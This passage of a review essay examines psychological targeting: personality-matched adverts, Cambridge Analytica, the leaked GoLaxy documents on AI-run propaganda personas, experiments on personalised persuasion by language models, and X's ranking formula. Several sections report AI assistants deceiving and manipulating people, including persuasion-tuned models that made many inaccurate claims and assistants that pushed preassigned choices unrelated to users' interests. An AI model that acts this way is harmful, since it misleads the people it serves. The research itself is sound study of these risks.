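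One week-long campaign showed women adverts for a British beauty retailer, written for either introverts or extraverts. Of about 1.58 million women who saw an advert matching their personality type, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of the 1.55 million who saw a mismatched one. Matching raised the purchase rate by 54 percent, but this was only about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. It made no difference to the number of clicks.

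The retailer would still have found this worthwhile. Each sale from the adverts written for extraverts cost £8.32 when they were shown to a matching audience and £15.93 when they were not. But the 54 percent comes from comparing a matched advert with a deliberately mismatched one, whereas most companies would otherwise show everybody the same ordinary advert.

A campaign for a puzzle game came closer to that comparison. Its audience seemed to be introverted, so the researchers tested the company's usual advert ("Ready? FIRE!") against a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day?"). The usual advert led to 32 installations per 10,000 people, and the gentler one led to 37. The gentler advert may have been more persuasive to everyone, introverted or not, although the researchers report further analysis suggesting this was not the whole explanation.

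In the remaining campaign, for a crossword app, the matching advert increased installs in only one of the two groups. People whose Likes suggested low openness, meaning a preference for the familiar, installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the matching advert (0.96 percent against 0.41 percent). Those whose Likes suggested high openness installed it slightly less often after seeing the matching advert, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

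Dean Eckles and co-authors raised a more basic objection in 2018. A proper experiment assigns people to treatments at random so that the groups are otherwise alike. Facebook's advertising system instead shows each advert to the people in the advertiser's chosen audience who it predicts will respond, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different sorts of people.

Suppose half of an audience are keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 2 in 10,000, and the other half buy at a rate of 1 in 10,000, whichever advert they see. If keen shoppers make up 80 percent of those who see the matching advert and 20 percent of those who see the mismatched one, the purchase rates will be 1.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. The matching advert will look 50 percent better even though the wording had no effect.

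The researchers replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. Their reply has some merit, because the system would have had to steer better customers towards one set of adverts among introverts and towards the opposite set among extraverts to produce the pattern in the beauty campaign. The effect on purchases also remained when the researchers controlled for age. But Facebook has data on much more than its users' age, and it could have sorted them by tastes that have little to do with personality, which only random assignment would rule out. In a separate exchange, *Reply to Sharp et al* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2018) rejected a suggestion that the researchers' findings refute the effectiveness of psychological targeting.

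The campaigns make it plausible that matching adverts to personality sells a few more products, but the true effect could be larger or smaller than they measured. Matz and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because they judged each person's personality from a single Like. None of the campaigns tried to change a political opinion. If votes moved at the same absolute rate as purchases in the beauty campaign, which nobody has shown, adverts that reached ten million people would move about 530 votes.

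### What Cambridge Analytica had and what it sold

In 2016 Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting the company's supposed success at moving voters from one candidate to another. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how the company would infer traits such as personality from people's online behaviour and personal data, then write messages that exploited each person's psychological vulnerabilities. Cambridge Analytica worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and many others around the world.

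Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through another company, Global Science Research, which had offered Facebook users a quiz app. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica wasn't involved in Brexit campaign, ICO says*, Global Science Research obtained data on both the users and their friends. One person taking the quiz could therefore expose many people who had never opened the app. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* puts the number of people affected at 87 million, most of them in the United States.

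*Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical*, an article on psychologists' part in the scandal, repeats a press account that the firm created psychological profiles of an even larger number of people, 230 million Americans. If this figure and the Facebook figure are both right, at least 143 million of those profiles contained none of the Facebook data. The data the company did have included friends of the quiz-takers, who had not necessarily taken any personality test, so a model would have had to predict their traits.

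The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017, according to its October 2020 letter to a parliamentary committee (ICO, 2020). It examined material it had seized from Cambridge Analytica under a warrant. The regulator concluded that the company's models and techniques were exaggerated and probably inaccurate, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*.

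The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, also wrote that the company and its parent, SCL, "were not involved in the EU referendum campaign in the UK", beyond some initial inquiries (quoted in City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules*). The Facebook data covered American voters, so it would have been little use in Britain. Her finding contradicts the many accounts, including *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, that list Vote Leave among the company's clients.

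Some newspapers treated the letter as an acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that the coverage wrongly suggested there had been no wrongdoing. The regulator's record supports that objection. The regulator had fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect its users' data, and the law firm Wiggin reports Denham as saying she would have looked to act against Cambridge Analytica too if it had still been trading.

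Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed votes. The regulator investigated how the company used data but did not run an experiment on voters. Its finding makes a large effect less likely, because a message is unlikely to suit someone's personality if the model has got that personality wrong, but a small effect is still possible. Trump's victory is poor evidence either way, because his campaign did many other things. Whether or not the targeting worked, people can object to it because someone whose friend took a quiz had not agreed to let a political consultancy look for their weaknesses.

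### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents that appeared to come from inside GoLaxy, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source seems to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Most of the pages are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

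The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the GoLaxy documents by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. In the documents, GoLaxy describes a product called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System, which is supposed to follow political events and opinion online, identify influential people, write material for particular audiences, and spread it through hundreds of fake accounts controlled from a central dashboard. Like Nix's talks, this description is a sales pitch, apparently written to impress senior figures at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state institution that founded GoLaxy.

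GoLaxy claims to collect 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese service WeChat, tens of millions of items from Weibo, and four million posts from X, but only 10,000 from Facebook. Its Taiwan database reportedly contains about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every resident. It also has detailed files on 170 politicians and a field for each political party's "attitude toward China". An analyst could use it to list the politicians who lead campaigns against Beijing in a particular town.

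The figures for Americans are less clear. The New York Times reports that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, over 2,000 political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. All the members named in the documents were Republicans. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) calls the 117 "sitting" lawmakers. But The Online Citizen describes a template for US elections with data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. The repeated 117 could be a coincidence, or somebody may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people. The documents do not show how detailed the profiles are or what GoLaxy wanted them for. A list of politicians' public positions would be easy to compile and fairly ordinary.

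The personas, fake online identities with consistent life stories and writing styles, have attracted the most attention. Goldstein told The Record that generative AI makes it possible to create personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual". Doublethink Lab found a more modest plan, in which GoLaxy would imitate the preferences and language of target audiences and build at least 100 personas that spoke Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English in ten scripted scenarios. The database held 23 million household records, so 100 personas would have been too few for most people in it to have one made for them.

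### What others have confirmed

GoLaxy told The New York Times that the information was "misinformation", that it had not built a bot network or worked on Hong Kong or any election, and that its products relied mainly on open-source data. It also called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation.

That last claim is hard to believe. GoLaxy's own website named the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its founder, and the company began removing references to its national security work after the newspaper contacted it. Former US officials said that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, adds that GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the academy's computing institute, and that the company had publicly listed security and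 military bodies among its clients.

Much less has been confirmed about what the technology can do. When the story broke, the documents were not yet public and Axios could not verify them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*). Goldstein and Benson have since put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*, and other researchers have used them to look for the fake accounts. Doublethink Lab was confident it had identified four, partly because GoLaxy engineers named in the documents had followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg reports that the accounts found so far were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Former US officials saw no evidence that GoLaxy had conducted influence operations in the United States.

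### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the question of effect

GoLaxy claims to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. It did this around the time of the 2020 national security law, which tightened China's control of the city. According to the documents, it then spread messages that played down public opposition to the law. Finding influential accounts is useful for propaganda, but it requires data on who has an audience more than insight into personality.

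The documents include a weekly opinion report for Taiwan's January 2024 election, covering 634,448 items of online content. In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The documents do not make clear whether GoPro generated or distributed any of those messages automatically. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposes, kept the presidency but came out weaker. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort had any effect.

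GoLaxy also used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policies and build support for "Zero Covid". The New York Times judges that this made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to drop the policy. In its own material, GoLaxy says only that the system has had "certain political effects", and gives no figures. None of the reported operations had a comparison group, so here too the effect on people's opinions is unknown.

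Goldstein and Benson were much less cautious, calling AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated" in an essay for the same newspaper. Some coverage also got the chronology wrong. Axios reported that GoLaxy had made personas with tools including a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had allegedly used them before Taiwan's election and against opponents of the Hong Kong law. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after the election and more than four years after the law. GoLaxy may well use the model now, as its website suggests, but it can't have used it in either operation.

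Ohlberg better explains what GoLaxy's customers are buying. Since 2016 the Chinese government has required official bodies at every level to respond promptly to public anger online, and officials' careers suffer when criticism escalates. Hospitals, courts and tax offices now buy software to spot complaints and organise people to post replies. GoLaxy is one of many firms in the large, competitive industry that sells it.

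Most of these systems still depend on human staff. One, from the company Beijing Wisdom Star, is mainly for monitoring commentators, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. An office can easily count the comments its staff post, but it is much harder to find out whether anybody believed them. If buyers are satisfied with the number of comments, firms can sell plenty of these systems without showing that they persuade people.

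### What generative AI changed

Cambridge Analytica's method required people to write the messages. In the beauty campaign, the researchers used ten adverts for two personality types. One advert for every combination of high and low scores on five traits would mean 2⁵ = 32 adverts, or 320 to cover ten political issues. A language model can draft all of these in minutes, and can first infer the traits from what people write. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that tailored messages written by ChatGPT influenced people more than untailored ones.

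Chinese firms have had trouble finding staff who can write convincingly for foreign audiences, and Ohlberg expects language models to ease the shortage. Unlike an advert, a persona can also reply to people, and its operator could use their answers to refine the next message. GoLaxy is experimenting with systems that would post and comment without human help, but in April 2026 fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. Lower costs may matter more than any one firm's technology. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that many more firms can now afford to offer such services.

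Benson went further in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, saying that the old limits of cost, scale and human labour "no longer apply". The documents give reasons to doubt this. A language model can write a million comments, but GoLaxy still needs believable accounts to post them from. A political advertiser can pay Facebook to deliver its messages, whereas GoLaxy has to use fake accounts that the platforms are trying to delete. To avoid detection, each persona must always post from the same device, with a stable internet address and in a fixed time zone. GoLaxy described creating convincing accounts as a bottleneck, and it was short of money.

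Propaganda can also do harm without persuading anyone. Ohlberg points out that even simple networks of fake accounts can censor people by mass-reporting their posts or flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment. Generative AI makes flooding cheaper, and flooding can drown out a conversation even if the psychological profiles used for targeting are wrong.

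## Experiments on personalised persuasion by language models

Cambridge Analytica and GoLaxy both sold the idea of tailoring messages to people, but neither showed that a tailored message works better than an ordinary one. Language models have made this much easier to test, because researchers can have a model write a separate message for each participant, randomly choose who gets a tailored one, and compare how much people's opinions change. In most of these experiments, the models persuaded people, but using information about the person made the messages only slightly more persuasive, if at all.

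### When tailoring can help

Sending different messages to different people helps only if they respond differently to the same message. Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups. Message A moves the first group 4 points on a 100-point opinion scale and the second group 0, while message B moves them 0 and 4. A campaign that sends everyone the same message gets an average shift of 2 points, whichever message it picks. Sending each group the message that suits it doubles the average to 4. If A instead moved the groups 3 and 2 points, and B moved them 2 and 3, one message for everyone would average 2.5 points and perfect targeting would average 3, so using personal data would add only half a point.

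Let *e*(*i*, *m*) be the effect of message *m* on person *i*. The most that tailoring can add is then

gain = meanᵢ [maxₘ *e*(*i*, *m*)] − maxₘ [meanᵢ *e*(*i*, *m*)],

which is the average effect when everyone gets their own best message, minus the effect of the single message that is best on average. The gain can be zero even if some people are far easier to persuade than others. If A moves the two groups 5 and 1 points and B moves them 4 and 0, A is the better message for both. A campaign could save money by advertising only to the first group, but it would have no reason to write a second advert.

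These figures assume that the campaign knows which group each person belongs to. If it guesses correctly with probability *q*, the gain in each of the first two examples is multiplied by 2*q* − 1. Facebook Likes can be used to place about 63 percent of people on the correct side of the average for extraversion, which makes the multiplier 0.26. The gain of 2 points then falls to about 0.5, and the gain of half a point falls to 0.13. The campaign might gain more by improving the wording. In the second example, a message that moved everybody 3.5 points would beat perfect targeting without using any personal data.

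### Adverts and political messages

Some of the best evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive comes from a 2024 study by Matz, Teeny and colleagues. They ran seven small experiments with samples totalling 1,788 people, although the 297 people in the last one had all taken part before. The researchers gave GPT-3 or ChatGPT very short instructions, such as a request for an iPhone advert aimed at a reserved person, and asked participants how persuasive they found the results. People tended to prefer messages written for their own personality or moral outlook. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were statistically significant, which by convention means chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5 percent of the time.

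Most of these comparisons were between messages written for different kinds of people, but the last experiment also compared tailored adverts with generic ones for the same products. ChatGPT wrote both, basing each participant's tailored advert on a personality test they had taken months earlier. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. Tailored adverts for Nike trainers made no significant difference. All prices were hypothetical. In an earlier experiment where each participant saw only one version of an advert or speech, matching it to the person improved ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate.

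Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether tailoring political messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. Their software inserted demographic and political details about each of 8,587 people into GPT-4's instructions, and the model immediately wrote a message for that person on a political issue. GPT-4's messages raised support for a position by as much as 12 percentage points in some cases. But the tailored messages raised support by 4.83 points on average, and the untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was not significant (P = 0.226, meaning that if tailoring had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time). Changing the number and type of personal details didn't make the tailored messages more persuasive either.

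### Debates and conversations

A persuader can't answer objections in a single message, so tailoring might work better in a conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report the most widely cited evidence for this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate questions live online, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

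In the main result, GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2 percent higher odds of bringing a participant closer to its side than a human opponent without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time.

The 81.2 percent figure includes both the effect of personal data and the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's own odds by roughly 49 percent. That effect is still large, but the evidence for it is much weaker (P = 0.04) than for the combined effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the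 81.2 percent as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal details. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and they found very similar language in the texts with and without personal details. Human opponents who received the same details did no better than those who had none. On the topics where people tend to hold the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with personal details no longer had a significant advantage over humans.

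Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both tailoring and conversation in the same experiments. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on the role of teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against participants' starting positions in one of four ways. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to what they had said about themselves. A third had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a therapy technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. There were also two control conditions.

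All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the interview best. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, but could easily have missed a gain of half a point, like the one in the second worked example.

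### The largest experiments

Detecting such a small gain requires far more participants. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults. The accepted manuscript reports 76,977 participants, but a later correction revised that count, so the figure is approximate.

Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across the experiments, the models argued about 707 political positions.

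The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to include the person's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, in the model's instructions. Another was to train the model on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age and political party. The most elaborate used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how much they are likely to change someone's mind. The reward model was trained on the same personal data and chose the reply it predicted would most persuade that particular person.

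On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real, but none of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Other changes mattered much more. Changing the models' instructions raised their persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, in which the model frames its argument to appeal to the audience's values.

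Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a huge body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. In one test, two open models produced at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a reward model that used no personal data picked the most promising one. This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. In another test, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points more than its August 2024 version did, a difference about eight times the average gain from personal data.

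The more persuasive models generally made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30 percent) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

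The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They suspect that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. Whatever the cause, a chatbot can mislead people without knowing anything about them.

### Tailoring to circumstances and tone

Two experiments from 2026 tested persuasion on practical decisions instead of politics and got opposite results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI assistant, and rank them again. The software had already given the assistant one of the six possible rankings to defend, whatever the participant preferred. For half of the participants, the assistant connected its arguments to their age,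 job, income, household and values. Separately, for half of all participants, it matched its tone to their personality.

Tailoring to people's circumstances clearly increased the share of participants who changed their ranking, from 42 of 120 (35.0 percent) to 71 of 120 (59.2 percent). It also moved rankings closer to the assistant's, by the equivalent of one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. Matching the assistant's tone had no reliable effect.

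But tailoring made almost no difference to participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they would be to invest in each company. Ratings for the assistant's favourite company rose relative to its least favourite by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without. Tailoring may have swayed close choices between similar companies without changing how much participants wanted to invest.

People who got advice tailored to their circumstances felt more influenced, but rated the assistant no higher for quality, correctness or trustworthiness. This is worrying because the assistant's recommendation had nothing to do with their interests. It might have told one nurse with two children to prefer company A because of her family, and another in the same position to prefer company C for the same reason. A firm that earned more commission on one investment could use the same technique to pitch it to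 almost any client.

In the other experiment, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant argued that the experts were exaggerating. Its arguments were the same for everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. In some versions it also had a warm tone, with praise and emojis.

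The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only the analogies or only the warmth weakened its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. None of these changes detectably affected the decision. In every version, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

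The two results may differ because the personal details were relevant in one case and not in the other. Someone's age and income affect which investments suit them, so an assistant can base arguments on them. A love of gardening has no bearing on the budget for a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies, which made the answers about 21 words longer, may have diluted the arguments, and that obvious tailoring may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

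### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. In the second worked example, a matched message moves people 3 points and a mismatched one moves them 2, a difference of 1 point. The benefit of targeting is only half a point, because sending everyone the same message would have moved them 2.5 points. Comparing matched with mismatched messages therefore doubles the apparent benefit, as it does in the first example. The 2017 study of personality-matched Facebook adverts mostly used this comparison.

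*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations. Messages tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the paper's two studies.

Measuring the benefit of personalisation requires a comparison group without it. Yazan and colleagues report that Lin and co-authors ran three experiments on political persuasion in which a chatbot adapted to the preferences people had given. Looking back over the results, Lin and co-authors identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with a non-personalised comparison group and found no significant difference between the two. Costello and co-authors also credited personalisation, but every persuasive conversation in their study was personalised.

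In a conversation, a model that has no profile of someone can still learn about them from what they write. If a participant says they oppose a new housing estate because their road already floods, the model can talk about drainage. In the investment experiment, even the assistant without a personal profile knew each participant's first ranking and their reasons for it. Experiments like this measure what a profile adds to what people reveal anyway, which is probably less than the full value of adapting to them. A model that writes one message to a stranger can't learn about them this way, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from a profile there either.

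Experiments have had mixed results on whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a large one. In their study, a message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them about 10.5. If conversation helps mainly because the model can supply more facts, as the larger study suggests, it could be much more persuasive without being any more personalised.

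Researchers also measure different outcomes and call all of them persuasion. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) variously recorded changes in attitude, intentions, compliance and how persuasive people thought a message was. One of these can change without the others. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people talk about charitable giving with chatbots that had different personalities, none of them tailored to the user. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. Similarly, the investors changed their rankings without thinking any better of the assistant. A high rating for a tailored advert is therefore weak evidence that it will change what someone does.

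### The sceptics and their critics

Hackenburg and Margetts conclude that current language models may influence people through the quality of their generic messages, and the later, larger experiments support this conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small gain from personalisation fits theories in which people respond to the same message in much the same way, as they do in the worked example where targeting added half a point. A campaign with a fixed budget would probably do better to improve its arguments before buying data on voters.

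Someone can doubt that targeting works and still accept that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. In the large British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

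The size of the gain depends both on how much people's responses differ and on how well the model can tell which message suits whom, so the small gain doesn't prove that people respond alike. If the models picked the right message only as reliably as Likes reveal extraversion, a measured gain of 0.43 points would imply that perfect knowledge would produce a gain of about 1.7 points. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how accurate the models' choices were, but it suggests that better data could still increase the gain.

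Those who argue that tailoring works say that most tests used profiles with little information. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, Teeny and Matz point out that people may not care much about their age group or party label, so there would be little to gain by appealing to it, and recommend using personality or moral values. This objection is fair for experiments that supplied only a few demographic facts, but less convincing for the large British study, where the model could read people's own explanations of their views. Even those explanations, though, were a few sentences about one issue, while a large platform may have years of a person's searches, purchases and messages.

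Most participants also spent only a few minutes with a model they would never use again, which is a poor test of a system that someone consults every day. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a longer trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Several changes in how people saw and used the chatbot came mainly from repeated contact, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. The trial did not test whether the chatbot could move people towards a position chosen in advance.

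A more serious gap is that none of the political experiments let a system learn, over many encounters, what persuades a particular person. The reward model in the British study was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, but it mostly learned what changes minds in general. A system that talked to the same person every week could try an appeal to fairness, switch to one about money if that failed, and keep a record of which worked.

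The closest thing to such a test is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a very small study in which 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn and adjusted its approach. People moved towards its position in 25 of these 47 conversations (53 percent), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26 percent). In the two conversations they had before learning about the sensors, they also rated the adaptive version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

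The chatbot might have achieved this without correctly inferring anyone's state from their bodily signals. The researchers gave it the signals together with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and withheld both in the other conversations. Its replies contained fewer questions when it had the signals, so people may simply have been responding to a more assertive style. A comparison chatbot with the same instructions but someone else's heart rate would have shown whether the personal data mattered.

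## X's feed and what its users say they want

A social media feed can influence someone for years without arguing for anything, whereas most of the persuasion experiments lasted a few minutes and gave a model a position to argue. The feed's software chooses among other people's posts, mainly to increase engagement. X, formerly Twitter, is a good place to check whether users want what such software picks, because the company has published its ranking formula and outside researchers have compared the feed with what users say they want.

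### Ranking by predicted engagement

In March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its recommendations and, separately, the formula it used to rank posts. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers who re-identified Netflix users, wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published its formula before. For every post a user might see, machine-learning models estimate how likely that user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

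score = 0.5 × *P*(like) + 1 × *P*(repost) + 27 × *P*(reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The weights shown here are the first that Twitter published, as quoted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an article from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

Suppose the software is comparing a friend's holiday photo with a post by a politician the user can't stand. It gives the photo a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and the politician's post a 5 percent chance of each. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are

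photo: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37

politician: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 27 = 0.025 + 1.35 = 1.375.

The politician's post scores much higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. The photo's lead of 15 percentage points in likes adds only 0.075 to its score, and a rival post can gain as much by being about 0.3 percentage points more likely to get a reply. The formula also does not include the reason for a reply, so an insult counts as much as a congratulation.

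Replies are much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to have a similar effect on the score. If a typical post had a 5 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, the two would contribute almost equally (0.025 and 0.027). The large weight on replies therefore doesn't prove that Twitter wanted arguments, but a post that is unusually likely to provoke replies will still gain a lot from it.

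Twitter did not release its trained models or the data behind them, because that would have violated users' privacy. Narayanan pointed out that outsiders therefore could not use the code to find out what kinds of content the system amplified. Researchers had to collect real users' feeds instead.

### The formula in 2026

X has since rebuilt the system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the version released in January 2026, which uses a transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind chatbots. In the documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, the engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The transformer predicts what each user will do, and the software still weights and combines those predictions.

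X added the working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). The software makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of that code. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004. A predicted report to the moderators has a weight of −234. The software multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

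When two users follow each other, X's feed now gives replies to their original posts a weight of 20 instead of 5. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained why in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that get attention by making people angry, and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. According to Bier, the change, made in July 2026, reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called it a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the original weight of 5, which makes it four times as large.

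With the August weights, the holiday photo would rank above the politician's post if the friend and the user follow each other and the user doesn't follow the politician. The photo would score 0.10 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.30, and the politician's post 0.75 × (0.025 + 0.05 × 5) = 0.21. If the friend didn't follow the user back, the photo would score only 0.15 and rank below the post. So the change plausibly reduced ragebait, but the estimate of how much comes from Bier, a former executive, and checking it would take a new audit.

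X keeps adjusting the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code released in early December 2026, gives a weight of −55.72 for a tap on "not interested", compared with −43.2 in August, and 0.708 for a like. One extra percentage point in the predicted chance of "not interested" now cancels about 79 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like. X has also built labels for posts that fish for replies, which would remove the score those posts earn from predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this was in effect.

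According to PostEverywhere, a company that sells tools for posting on social media, X has used Grok since November 2025 to sort even the Following tab by predicted engagement, though a chronological version is still available to users who look for it.

### An audit of 806 users

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. That is a revealed preference for ranking, but it does not show whether people would have chosen the posts that kept them there. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this question with 806 American users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

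Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and said how it made them feel about each side.

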